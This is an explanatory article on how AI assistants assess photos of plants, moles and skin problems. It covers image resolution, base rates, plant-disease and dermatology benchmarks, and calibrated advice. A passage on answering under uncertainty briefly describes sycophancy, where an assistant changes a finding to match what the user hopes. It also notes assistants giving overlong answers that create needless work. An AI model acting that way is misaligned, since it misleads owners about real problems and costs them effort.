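# How AI assistants should judge photos of things people own, grow or make

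## What people ask of a photo, and what one photo can show

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People send them photos of things they own, grow or make, such as an ailing plant, a mole, a limping dog, a painting or a patched ceiling, and ask what is wrong with them or how good they are. The answer comes from a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes text back.

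A typical request consists of a photo of a potted plant with yellow lower leaves and the question "is it dying?"

### The questions inside a request

Someone who asks "is it dying" about a plant could be asking any of at least six questions: what the plant is, what state it is in, what caused that state, how good a specimen it is compared with others of its kind, what it is worth, and what to do now. For a supermarket houseplant, the question of worth may just mean whether the plant is worth the trouble of saving. Read literally, "is it dying" concerns the plant's state and its future, but most owners who type it probably want to know the cause and the remedy.

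A model can get some of these answers right and others wrong. For example, it may correctly name a plant's species and describe its yellowing but give the wrong cause, and then its advice will probably be wrong too. It helps to separate findings from verdicts. A finding is a statement about what is visible or true, such as "brown spots with yellow rims" or "leaf spot fungus". A verdict is the judgement the user takes away about how good, serious or valuable something is, or what to do. Someone who photographs a mole mainly needs to know whether to see a doctor. A watercolour may have no fault to explain, and the painter wants to know how good it is.

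*MIRAGE* (Dongre, Gui and colleagues, 2025) sorts real plant questions drawn from 218,000 exchanges on Ask Extension, an online service where experts linked to American universities answer the public's questions about gardens, crops and pests. The categories cover identification (of a plant, an insect or a disease) and management (treating disease, controlling pests, general care, weeds). None of them covers quality or worth, which suits a service people use for help with plant problems.

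People who ask for a description of something they made may want to know how it affects others. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used a photo app built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One man photographed his own clay sculptures and asked the app to describe them part by part because he wanted to know how a sighted person would interpret them. The app was much better at describing photos in general than at answering specific questions. Its opening descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but its replies to the participants' own questions were wrong 22.2% of the time, and it declined to answer another 10.8%.

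Users also often leave out part of what they mean. For *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 photo questions from Korean online communities, such as "How do I remove this?" with a picture of a metal fitting stuck in a ceiling. A model rewrote each question to spell out what the asker meant, and people checked the rewrites. With the rewritten questions and the same images, OpenAI's GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and gains across six models ranged from about 8 to 22 points. Clearer intent explains only part of the gain, because the rewrites also described things visible in the photo that the model would otherwise have had to identify itself.

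### How the image reaches the model

Software cuts a photo into small square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers, which a vision-language model processes together with the words of the question. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, gives the patch size for Claude models as 28 by 28 pixels; OpenAI uses 32 by 32. Each patch takes computing time, so the companies cap the number of patches and shrink photos that exceed the cap. Under Anthropic's published resizing rule, a common phone photo of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels shrinks to about 2,212 by 1,659 on recent Claude models, which keeps roughly 30% of the pixels, and to about 1,269 by 952 on the others, which keeps roughly 10%. A leaf spot 60 pixels wide in the original ends up about 33 pixels wide on the recent models and about 19 on the others, where it is narrower than a single patch.

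How much of a photo's detail reaches the model depends on the company and the setting. Google's *Media resolution* gives a default budget of 1,120 tokens (the units in which these models take in material) per image for Gemini 3 and 4, with settings from 280 to 2,240. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra keeps an ordinary phone photo at its original size by default, but its low-detail setting shrinks it to fit 512 by 512 pixels. An app built on any of these models may use a cheaper, less detailed setting, so fine webbing or a hairline crack that the owner sees clearly on the phone can disappear before the model processes the photo. Cropping the photo to the relevant part before sending it avoids much of this loss.

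### What a single photo leaves out

Other losses happen when the owner takes the picture, and no setting brings them back.

A photo shows only the surfaces that face the camera. A yellowing plant's roots are hidden in the soil, and many leaf pests live on the undersides of leaves. A ceiling stain shows where water came out, which may be some way from the leak. A photo also can't convey touch or smell. A gardener can push a finger into the pot to feel whether the soil is soaked, and rotting roots often smell sour. A vet can press along a dog's leg and watch for a flinch.

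A photo also loses scale unless something of known size is in the frame. A mole 3 millimetres across can fill a close-up in the same way as one 12 millimetres across. A photo does record colour, but not reliably, because phone software adjusts colours to suit the lighting and a warm bulb can make a green leaf look yellowish. The model also makes errors of its own. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on images that ordinary people read without trouble. The best of them solved 69.2% of the colour questions, even though a question counted as solved if any one of three tries was right.

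A photo also shows only one instant. Two leaves that yellowed over a winter look the same in a photo as two that yellowed since Tuesday, but they call for different responses. A lump that has not changed in ten years looks like one that appeared last month, and a limp barely shows in a still photo. The photo may also leave out the surroundings, such as how far the pot stands from the window or whether there is a radiator underneath. Phones usually store the date in the image file, and often the place, but Anthropic states that Claude receives no such data with an image, and OpenAI states that its models do not process it. The model gets the month and the region only if somebody types them in.

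Dongre and colleagues marked about 13% of their single-exchange plant questions (3,934 of roughly 29,650) as depending on time, place or farming context that the question and photos did not contain. The models they tested also improved little when given such facts. Adding date and location raised the identification accuracy of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, by only 1.6%.

A photo is also a selected sample, because someone chose what to photograph and in what light. A worried owner tends to pick the worst leaf, which makes the plant look sicker than it is, and a painter may pick the light that flatters the canvas. Often nothing in the picture reveals how the photographer made these choices.

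### Look-alike causes and base rates

Yellow lower leaves are a good example of look-alike causes, different causes that produce nearly the same picture. Too much water can turn them yellow, and so can too little nitrogen or too little light. When the picture does not separate the candidates, a sensible guess has to lean on the base rate, which is how common a cause is among similar cases before anyone considers the photo. Bayes' rule combines the two:

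P(cause | photo) = P(photo | cause) × P(cause) ÷ P(photo)

The left side is the probability of a cause given the photo. On the right, P(photo | cause) is how often that cause would produce a photo like this one, P(cause) is the base rate, and P(photo) is the overall chance of such a photo. Dividing by P(photo) makes the results add up to 1. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured from houseplants, and assume that exactly one of the three causes is at work.

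| Cause | Base rate | Chance of this photo under the cause | Product | Probability after the photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much water | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Too little nitrogen | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Too little light | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The products add up to 0.56, and dividing each by 0.56 gives the last column. The photo has hardly changed the probabilities. It shifts the odds between two causes only by the ratio of their entries in the middle column. For water against nitrogen that ratio is 0.6 to 0.6, so the odds stay at 5 to 3. The photo is weak evidence against poor light, since water was 2.5 times as probable as light beforehand and is 3.75 times as probable afterwards. An assistant that announces "you are overwatering it" will be right in a little over half of such cases, compared with half if it had not looked at the photo.

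The 0.6 is how often an overwatered plant yields a picture like this, which doesn't depend on the observer, so even one who took in every pixel perfectly would still arrive at 0.54. Suppose instead that the photo also shows a saucer full of standing water, and that a photo like that has a chance of 0.3 under overwatering and 0.05 under each of the other causes. The probability of overwatering then rises to 0.86. A model that overlooks the saucer would stay near 0.54, so in this case a better model would give a better estimate.

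The base rates are as open to doubt as the photo. The 0.5 should describe plants whose owners are worried enough to send a picture, which may differ from houseplants in general, and it would change with the species and the season. The answer to a question about watering could easily change the odds more than the photo did.

### Limits of the model and limits of the photo

The two pictures of the plant show that an answer can fail because of the model or because of the photo. When a model overlooks the saucer, it misses information that is in the photo. A better model can fix that, so the owner can try a stronger one or wait a few months for one. When the frame holds only yellow leaves, the information isn't there and no model can supply it, so it has to come from another picture, a fact from the owner, or a test.

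When a model misjudges a photo, researchers can show the same photo to people who know the subject to help tell whether the model or the photo is the limit. Their answers are checked against a reference standard, which is a better test such as a biopsy, a laboratory culture or an examination in person. If the experts answer correctly, the model is at fault. If they also disagree with the reference standard, the photo may not show enough, though a model might still pick up patterns that people miss.

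*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of 18 AI models. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants, and 58% of the questions come with an image. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each model answered every question six times, without tools such as web search or code. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people solved its original question, which typically took them about a minute. So when a model fails a question that depends on an image, the image is very unlikely to be the reason.

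The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across four tries at each of the four variants. Small error rates compound over sixteen answers, so Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries but by 29.4 points on the stricter measure. If the same is true of plant photos, an owner who sends nearly the same picture twice may well get two different answers.

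Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. Mistakes about position, direction or the path of a line made up 31% of the total, and miscounts another 23%. Objects that were partly hidden or overlapping, as leaves often are in photos, played a part in 16% of the failed cases. Visual errors were common partly because many questions had images, but the models were also less reliable on those questions than on text, even though people found the visual questions easiest. On the stricter measure, the top nine models scored 83% to 97% on question families without images and 64% to 89% on families with them. Longer reasoning helped little with vision. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort lowered its score by 42.4 points on mathematical and procedural questions but by only 3.1 points on visual ones.

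These figures are not error rates for everyday photos. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and most of the images are AI-generated. A language model also assigned the causes of error, although a second one attributed almost the same share to perception (72%). The changes between model versions are more informative, because a limit of the model should shrink as models improve. On the vision families, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% by the strict measure and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90.2%. Claude Fable rose from 30.5% to 62.4% between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

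Su and colleagues found much lower scores in the same month. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score of their eight models, 65.6%, but scored 27.5% on counting. They had also discarded questions that models found easy, and they did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least part of the gap between the two tests comes from the choice of questions and models. In one of their examples, a speech bubble contained the letters "cirto", and all four models whose answers they print read "grito", the Spanish for "shout". The models gave the word one would expect in a bubble of that shape, so the base rate outweighed evidence that was plainly on the page. The same mistake could easily happen with a photo of a plant that has a rare disease.

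Neither test can show when a photo is not enough, because both keep only questions that the image can answer. Tests built from real requests often have the same limitation. Gauba, Pi and colleagues (2025) drew the plant questions in *AgMMU* from real conversations with experts, then removed cases in which the expert's answer was unclear or sent the owner to a laboratory or an arborist. The filter makes sense because a test needs an answer key, but it must have removed many cases in which a photo was not enough. Even a score of 100% on the remaining questions would not show how often a photo of a sick plant is enough to answer the owner's question.

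*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on photographs from real hospital skin consultations, which include awkward cases. From the photographs alone, GPT-4.1 had the right diagnosis among its top three guesses in 24.65% of cases. Adding the referring clinician's notes raised this to 38.93%, so the notes evidently supplied information that the model had not obtained from the photographs. It is harder to say how much of the gain reflects a limit of the photographs, since some notes already suggested a diagnosis (accuracy was 32.24% with notes that did not) and notes can also compensate for a model's misreading of a photograph. Some misreading certainly occurred, as dermatologists who reviewed answers from several freely downloadable models traced most of the failures to visual features that the models had missed or misread. The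 photographs probably contained useful information that the models missed, but still not enough for a diagnosis.

### When the photo does not settle the question

Overwatering has a probability of only 0.54 in the yellowing plant example, so an answer has to deal with the remaining uncertainty. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. A well-calibrated assistant that put overwatering at 54% in a thousand such cases would be right in about 540 of them. A hedge is wording that signals uncertainty, such as "probably" or "I can't tell from this photo". How often a model hedges depends partly on its developer. Kelly and colleagues found doubt or alternative answers in 39% of the wrong answers from Anthropic's models, 14% of those from Google's and 7% of those from OpenAI's. They did not label correct answers in the same way, so their data don't show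 whether the models that hedged more did so more often when they were wrong.

Sycophancy is changing a finding or verdict to fit what the user believes or hopes. A plant owner who writes "it's only thirsty, right?" has given no evidence about the soil, but the assistant's answer may still change.

Abstention is declining to give a finding because the evidence does not support one. *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions that an image cannot answer into four types. Some, such as why a plant's leaves are yellow, depend on context outside the picture. Some rest on a false premise, like a question about the flowers of a plant that has none. Others are too vague, and the rest are subjective or philosophical. Across more than 12,000 such questions, 28 models declined only 21.3% of the time on average. Those models are now old, and the figure is lower because the researchers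 kept questions that strong models of the time tended to answer anyway. The last type is debatable. It would include "Is my painting any good?", and refusing would count as the honest response, but a painting teacher who saw the same photo could tell the painter something true and useful about the composition.

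## Diagnosing sick plants from photos

To diagnose a sick plant, an assistant usually has to identify the plant and then find the cause. Some apps now identify plants from good photos almost as reliably as botanists do. Finding the cause is much harder, and how well an app identifies species is a poor guide to how well it diagnoses.

### Naming the plant

Flora Incognita, a free app for identifying wild plants, has one of the highest published scores. In 2024 Michael Rzanny and colleagues tested it on 842 photos that professional botanists had already identified, and the plant-science site Botany One reports that it named 98.8% of them correctly. Where the app disagreed with the original label, three experts rechecked the photo, consulting specialists on difficult groups such as lady's mantle. After this review, 819 of the app's identifications counted as definitely right, eight as definitely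 wrong and 14 as unsettled. If the unsettled ones are treated as errors, the app scores about 97%. But the experts rechecked only the disagreements, so a photo that both the botanist and the app had misnamed would still have counted as correct.

In earlier studies, the best apps were about 87% accurate. The apps have probably improved since, but Rzanny and colleagues also found that apps use different botanical names for the same plant, so a correct answer under an old name can look like an error.

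Scores are lower when the photos are less favourable. Michigan State University's *Plant identification?* describes a test from autumn 2025 in which weed science students worked in groups, with no coaching on how to photograph plants. Each group photographed ten plants on campus and confirmed the names with their instructor, then gave the same unedited photos to three apps and three AI assistants. An answer counted as correct only if it got both the genus and species right, and as partly correct if only the genus was right or the right name came lower down a list of suggestions.

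PictureThis, a commercial plant app, came first with 76% correct and another 11% partly correct. ChatGPT followed with 54%, or 68% counting partly correct answers. Google Lens, Gemini, Copilot and Seek came next, in that order, with scores from 48% down to 28%. The university does not name the model versions, and AI assistants can improve a lot in a year, so ChatGPT may have caught up since.

The choice of plants explains some of the gap between 76% and 98.8%. Each group had to include seedlings and grasses that were not in flower, and PictureThis correctly named only 36% of the grass seedlings and 57% of the non-flowering grasses. Telling grasses apart depends on several small parts, such as the ligule, a thin flap where the leaf blade meets the stem, and one photo can't show them all. The university suggests sending a professional several close-ups and, if those aren't enough, a piece of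 the plant.

The class also found that the AI assistants read file names and any plant signs in the picture, so the students had to remove both. Owners should instead leave the nursery label in the frame, but the assistant may then identify the plant from the label rather than the leaves.

Plant identification apps vary a lot in accuracy. Researchers at Leeds and Galway tested six of them on 38 herbaceous species, and some got at least one species in five wrong, according to the University of Leeds' *Phone apps unable to identify one in five plants*. That is a serious error rate when checking whether a plant is poisonous. *What plant is that?*, an older test of ten apps on British plants, found no consistent difference between pointing a phone at a living plant and at a photo of that plant on a computer screen.

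### Why the cause is harder than the name

A photo of almost any part of a plant carries some evidence of its species, because species affects the flowers, leaves and stems. Damage shows on a leaf in far fewer ways. The leaf can turn yellow or brown, develop spots, curl or go limp, and fungi, bacteria, insects, nutrient shortages and watering mistakes all produce some of these signs. The cause may also be in the roots or soil, or it may be gone, such as a caterpillar that has eaten and left.

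Gardeners and plant clinics are familiar with the following pairs of causes, which produce similar symptoms. A simple test can tell the two causes in each pair apart, which is often impossible from a photo of the leaves.

| What the photo shows | Two possible causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| A potted plant with limp leaves | Dry soil, or roots rotting in wet soil | Push a finger a few centimetres into the soil, then slide the plant out of its pot. Healthy roots are firm and usually pale, and rotten ones are brown and soft. |
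| Dull leaves with a faint yellow mottling | Spider mites, or a shortage of nutrients | Hold white paper under a leaf and tap it. Mites look like dust that crawls. |
| Dark spots on a tomato leaf | Bacteria, or a fungus | Put a thin slice from the edge of a spot in a drop of water under a microscope. Bacteria stream out of the cut in a cloud. |

An owner can do the first two tests in a minute, but the third usually needs a plant clinic. A wrong guess can make things worse. Watering a limp plant with rotting roots speeds up the rot, and most fungicides do nothing against bacteria.

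### From laboratory leaves to garden photos

For several years, published accuracy figures made software look nearly perfect at diagnosing plant disease from photos. Most of these figures came from tests on PlantVillage, a public collection of leaf photos released in 2015. In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained and tested image classifiers on its 54,306 photos. These classifiers pick one label from a fixed list, here 38 combinations of a crop with a disease or with good health. They can't describe what is in a photo or ask a question. The best one correctly labeled 99.35% of the photos held back from training.

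They then collected 121 photos from one set of outside sources and 119 from another, including university extension services, which advise farmers and gardeners. Accuracy fell to 31.40% and 31.69%. The classifier had still learned something, since random guessing would have scored 2.63%, and its top five guesses included the right label for 53% of one set and 66% of the other. Extension services publish such photos to show people what a disease looks like, so it's probable that the photos contained enough information and that most of the fall reflects a limit of the model.

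PlantVillage photos show single leaves, facing up, on a plain background. Mohanty and colleagues worried that a classifier might learn the lighting or the backdrop instead of the disease, so they also trained on versions with the background cut away. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggested that the background wasn't the problem. *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (2022) showed that the worry was justified. A model given only eight background pixels from each photo could still use them to predict the labels, and cutting the background away did not remove the bias.

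This can happen if a photographer takes all the healthy leaves in one session and all the diseased ones in another. The light and camera settings then differ between the groups, which changes how both the leaf and the background look. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection* (2026) proposes testing a model on the whole photo, on the leaf alone and on the background alone. If the model does well on backgrounds alone, it must be using something other than symptoms in that test.

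Training on more varied photos closes much of the gap, at least for a short list of diseases. *Crop-saving with AI*, a review of the field, describes a classifier for six tomato leaf diseases that was trained on both laboratory and field photos. It scored 99.60% on the laboratory photos and 93.70% on the field ones.

Longer lists of possible diagnoses are harder. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) tested four models on 27 labels from PlantDoc, a collection of photos taken in ordinary growing conditions. Gemma 4 E4B, a small vision-language model from Google, scored highest, at 68.5%. The better of the two conventional classifiers scored about 64%. It did well on corn rust and powdery mildew of squash, which both look distinctive, but badly on early and late blight of potato and bacterial spot of tomato, which all produce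 dark patches on leaves.

Knowing the crop also helps. When Mohanty and colleagues limited the choice to labels for the right crop, accuracy on the outside photos rose to 48% in one set and 55% in the other. The accuracy expected from random guessing also rose, to 23% and 31%, because fewer labels remained. Most owners know what they planted, so they can easily improve the answer by typing the plant's name.

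### Real questions from gardeners

An assistant answering an owner has to identify the problem without a list of 27 labels to choose from. MIRAGE, which Dongre and colleagues built from questions and photos people sent to Ask Extension, is the closest to a realistic test. In the single-exchange part, a model gets one question with its photos and has to answer straight away. The main test set has 8,184 exchanges. In 4,324 of them, the person asks for the name of a plant, an insect or a disease, and in the rest, the person asks what to do.

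For the naming questions, three language models judged each answer against the expert's. An answer was right if it gave the expert's name or any accepted synonym, scientific or common. The right genus with the wrong species scored nothing. Each tested model answered every question three times and all three judges marked every answer, so a score averages nine marks per question. The judges mostly agreed.

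Dongre and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored highest of 22 models, at 43.9%. Among open models, which anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored highest, at 29.8%. The table shows the average of the three judges' marks for four of the models.

| Model | Plants | Insects and pests | Diseases | All naming questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.9% | 34.1% | 45.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 30.5% | 40.5% | 39.3% |
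| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 26.5% | 40.8% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 32.1% | 23.9% | 30.9% | 29.8% |

In this test, models seem to identify diseases about as well as plants, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to do better on diseases. This is probably because of how the researchers chose the questions. They removed exchanges in which the expert was unsure, asked for more information or sent the owner elsewhere, and such replies are likely to be most common for questions about diseases. The test set also covers 639 diseases and 4,485 plants, so a model has far fewer disease names to confuse.

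The reference standard is also weak. Most of the Ask Extension experts had only the owner's description and photos, the same evidence as the model, and no laboratory confirmed their answers. The 43.9% therefore measures how often GPT-4.1 matched a confident expert. Its actual accuracy could be higher or lower.

This is also not the success rate to expect for a common houseplant. Dongre and colleagues included every plant, pest and disease in their collection at least once in the test, so rare ones make up a far larger share of the test than of the questions people ask in an ordinary week.

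Models do worst on rare things. Dongre and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, extra training on 17,532 other exchanges. Its accuracy on names that occurred in the training material rose from 22.3% to as much as 28.4%. On names that did not occur there, it made no real progress and reached only 14.6%. Roughly 8 points of that 14-point gap seem to have existed before the training. Most of the missing names had very few examples in the archive, and the model had probably seen little of them anywhere. The researchers did not publish the same comparison for GPT-4.1, so the gap may be smaller in stronger models.

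Scores were higher for advice than for naming the problem. On questions about what to do, GPT-4.1 averaged 3.24 out of 4 for accuracy, with about 3.1 for treating diseases and pests and 3.45 for general care. One likely reason is that sensible advice often suits several causes. Removing the worst leaves and watering the soil instead of the foliage helps against many leaf spots, even if the assistant misidentifies them. GPT-4.1 may also have had an advantage because the researchers had used it to expand many of the experts' answers with material from web pages the experts linked to.

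In *AgMMU*, Gauba and colleagues turned facts from Ask Extension conversations into multiple-choice and open-ended questions. GPT-4o averaged 85.25% when it chose from four answers and 17.79% when it had to produce its own. The two scores are not quite comparable, because the open-ended questions include long answers that earn partial credit, and GPT-4o had written the wrong options for the multiple-choice questions. Even so, a multiple-choice score is a poor guide to how well a model will do when an owner sends a photo and asks what is wrong.

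The researchers also had people examine 150 wrong answers. They attributed 56.5% to missing knowledge and 18.5% to misreading the image. In another 22.8%, the model corrected itself when asked to explain its reasoning. In *Humanity's First Exam*, by contrast, perception accounted for most errors, but those questions needed little specialist knowledge. Some of the errors labelled as missing knowledge may instead be due to the limits of the photo. If a model described a spot correctly but named the wrong one of two look-alike causes, the error would be labelled as missing knowledge even if nobody could have told the causes apart from the picture.

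### Newer models and consumer apps

*Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026) found the same weakness when it asked models a series of questions leading from symptoms to a diagnosis. The models described features like yellow spots and dead leaf edges well but struggled to combine them into a diagnosis. Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, did best, scoring 0.444 for identifying the disease and 0.188 for what the paper calls clinical utility.

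The 0.444 is close to GPT-4.1's score on MIRAGE, but the questions and scoring differ, so the similarity doesn't show that progress has stopped. The paper dates from April 2026, and the PlantDoc comparison from August used only small models, so the strongest assistants of late 2026 are probably better than either set of scores suggests, especially at noticing details.

Many owners use a dedicated app instead of an assistant, but there is little evidence about how well these apps work. *Evaluating Plant Disease Detection Mobile Applications* (Siddiqua, Kabir and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 17 apps that offered to detect plant diseases, chosen from 606 found in three app stores. Only Plantix, an app designed for farmers, could identify the plant, detect the disease and suggest a treatment. But the three raters were software developers and computer science graduates who scored each app's features.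 An app earned top marks for disease detection if it automatically diagnosed a plant from a photo, and the scale did not measure how often the diagnosis was right.

Independent tests of Plantix or PictureThis against confirmed diagnoses are hard to find. Recommendations are easier to find. For example, *The Savvy Sage*, from the University of California's agriculture division, describes Plantix as excelling at diagnosing plant diseases. PictureThis also offers disease diagnosis, but its 76% in the Michigan test is for naming plants, not for diagnosing disease.

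A fair test would compare an app with people who know the disease and with the people who will use the app. *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* made this comparison for an app designed to detect two viral diseases of cassava, a tropical root crop. The researchers also tested the experts who had supplied the app's training data, a sensible precaution because an app trained on wrong labels will repeat the mistakes.

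CIRAD's *Identifying plant diseases using artificial intelligence* (2026) announced that Pl@ntNet, a plant identification platform that this French research organisation helps to run, had opened a disease service for public testing. The service covers many crops and regions, whereas earlier tools usually handled one. CIRAD describes the result as an initial diagnosis and warns that images of tropical plants are in short supply, so the service may well be weaker in the tropics, where farmers have the fewest experts to ask.

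### What an assistant can say about a leaf spot

Suppose someone sends a photo of a tomato plant with brown, yellow-rimmed spots on its lower leaves. An assistant can describe the spots and say which leaves have them, since models do this well. It can also say that the pattern fits a fungal or bacterial leaf spot, but it should not present either as certain unless the photo shows something distinctive, such as the target-like rings typical of early blight. How strongly it leans towards one cause should also depend on how common each cause is, as in the example of the yellowing houseplant.

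When a photo doesn't show whether a fungus or bacteria caused leaf spots, the assistant can still suggest picking off the spotted leaves and keeping water off the rest, which makes sense in either case and costs almost nothing. It should recommend a fungicide only when there is good evidence of a fungus that warrants one, because fungicides cost money, expose people and insects to a chemical, and usually won't work if the cause is bacterial. It should also tell the owner that existing spots won't heal, and to look for spots on new leaves instead.

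Often the right advice is to do nothing. A few spots on the older leaves of an established tree or shrub late in the season rarely matter, because the plant is about to drop those leaves anyway. Hail, wind and accidental knocks can also leave marks that look alarming but don't spread. The PlantVillage dataset labels leaves only as healthy or as having a particular disease, so a classifier trained on those labels has to classify a torn leaf as one or the other.

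Assistants tend to say too much. Dongre and colleagues describe a person worried about damaged bark on a tree. GPT-4.1 explained how trees respond to wounds, gave advice on preventive care and listed several steps to take. An open model suggested a possible fungal infection or water stress. The human expert wrote briefly that the damage was not serious and recommended no treatment. The longer answers would have given the owner unnecessary work, though they might look more careful.

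How readily an assistant reassures a grower has to depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Late blight can ruin a potato or tomato crop within days in wet weather, and its first dark patches can look like a milder disease. If patches are spreading quickly on either crop, the assistant should mention late blight even if another cause is more likely, and tell the grower to check the undersides of the leaves for white fuzz and get a sample to a plant clinic straight away.

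## Judging moles and rashes from photos

A wrong answer about a mole can do more harm than one about a leaf spot, which can lose a gardener a crop. Melanoma, a cancer of the skin's pigment cells, is usually curable early but much harder to cure once it has spread, so missing it can be fatal.

There is better evidence on judging skin from photos than on judging plants. Dermatologists have diagnosed patients from photos since the 1990s, a practice called teledermatology, and researchers have often compared these diagnoses with ones made in person. Those comparisons give a rough upper limit on how accurately an assistant could judge the same photos.

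### What dermatologists can tell from a photo

*Diagnostic reliability in teledermatology* (Bourkas, Barone and colleagues, 2023) pooled 44 studies with about 52,000 patients. On average, a doctor working from photos and a doctor who saw the patient in person gave the same main diagnosis in 68.9% of cases. Agreement in individual studies ranged from 13.9% to 98.0%, so the average is a poor guide to any one clinic.

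When two doctors both examined the patient in person, they agreed 82.4% of the time, so photos seem to account for only about 13 of the 31 percentage points of disagreement. Agreement between photo and in-person diagnoses was 71% when the doctor who saw the patient in person was a dermatologist and 44% when it was a non-specialist, though in the second case the non-specialist may often have been the one who was wrong. Agreement with laboratory examination of tissue was lower, at 55.7%, but doctors mostly take tissue from lesions that worry or puzzle them, so those cases were probably harder.

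A newer and larger analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of teledermatology for skin diseases* (Martyin, Meznerics and colleagues, 2026), found somewhat higher agreement, at 76%. It pooled 139 studies in which dermatologists or dermatology trainees made both diagnoses. The two analyses differ on whether the camera matters. Bourkas and colleagues found 59.8% agreement with phones and tablets against 71.7% with digital cameras, and better results when the photographer had been trained. Martyin and colleagues found no significant difference by device or training. They included studies in which patients took their own photos, which Bourkas and colleagues left out, so their result is closer to the situation of someone at home with a phone. But the studies vary so much that the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

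*Diagnostic Accuracy of Smartphone-Based Patient-Initiated Store-and-Forward Teledermatology* (Stragyte, Mikalauskas and colleagues, 2026) tested how well dermatologists could diagnose skin problems from patients' own photos. At a Lithuanian hospital, 83 adults photographed their skin problems and uploaded the pictures. Two dermatologists, one experienced and one with less than two years of practice, diagnosed each case from the photos alone and then examined the patient, usually within a week. The experienced dermatologist's photo and in-person classifications matched in 91.6% of cases, and the less experienced dermatologist's matched in 90.4%.

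These figures are less impressive than they sound because they are based on only two classes, lesions made of pigment cells and everything else. Ordinary moles and melanomas both belong to the first class, so a dermatologist could mistake one for the other and still count as correct. The exact diagnoses differed in about a quarter of the 83 cases, 20 for the experienced dermatologist and 19 for the beginner. Both recognised the two melanomas from the photos, but neither recognised that the one confirmed carcinoma, a cancer that starts in other skin cells, was malignant. Three cancers are far too few to estimate how often dermatologists miss cancer in photos. The dermatologists knew their earlier answers when they examined the patients, which probably raised the agreement.

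The two dermatologists agreed with each other more often from the photos (80 of 83 cases) than in person (72 of 83). One likely explanation is that they tended to make the same natural guess from a photo, while an examination gave them more evidence to weigh differently. If so, when two assistants give the same answer about a photo, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

A doctor's examination can reveal things that an ordinary photo doesn't show. Dermatologists look at moles through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that reveals structures under the surface. *Advancements in Diagnosis of Neoplastic and Inflammatory Skin Diseases* (Federico, Cassalia and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that found doctors detect 90% of melanomas with a dermatoscope and 71% with the naked eye. For a scaly rash, a doctor can scrape off some flakes, dissolve them in potassium hydroxide and look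 for fungus under a microscope. This test detects 80% to 95% of ringworm-type infections. Under an ultraviolet lamp, vitiligo glows milky white, while a fungal infection that also leaves pale patches glows yellow or orange.

Photos work better for deciding whether a lesion needs attention than for naming it. Martyin and colleagues estimate that dermatologists looking for skin cancer remotely flag 94% of cancers (sensitivity) and clear 82% of harmless lesions (specificity), though some of the studies behind those figures supplied dermatoscope images as well as ordinary photos. *Store-and-Forward Teledermatology for Assessing Skin Cancer in 2023* describes an earlier review of 22 studies that gave similar estimates of 94.9% and 84.3%. Usually only the most suspicious lesions go to a laboratory, so the rest are often checked against another dermatologist's opinion. A cancer that both dermatologists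 missed would then count as correctly cleared.

### Skin apps and ChatGPT

Several apps offer to assess moles without a doctor. In *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2020) found only nine studies of six such apps. The most closely studied, a European app called SkinVision that sorts photos by risk, had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78% for cancers and precancerous lesions. But clinicians took the photos, and in most of the studies they also chose the lesions. In one study, the app could not assess 45% of the images. Freeman and colleagues expected the apps to do worse with ordinary users. American regulators had already fined the marketers of two of the six apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, for deceptive claims about melanoma.

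In *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, Jahn, Navarini and colleagues (2022) tested SkinVision on 1,204 pigmented lesions from 114 patients who had had melanoma or were at high risk of it. The app flagged 224 lesions, and dermatologists using dermatoscopes flagged nine. Biopsies of 61 lesions confirmed six melanomas. The app and the dermatologists had each flagged five of the six, although one detection more or fewer would change either detection rate by 17 percentage points. Among the biopsied lesions that weren't melanoma, the app had cleared 60% and the dermatologists 92.7%.

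Jahn and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 41.3% for the app, but this is less worrying than the number of false alarms. SkinVision flagged 31 of the 75 lesions that the dermatologists or at least one of two body-scanning systems had found suspicious, or that otherwise fell outside the clearly benign group. Most of these lesions were probably harmless, so the figure mainly measures how often the app's results matched other imperfect assessments.

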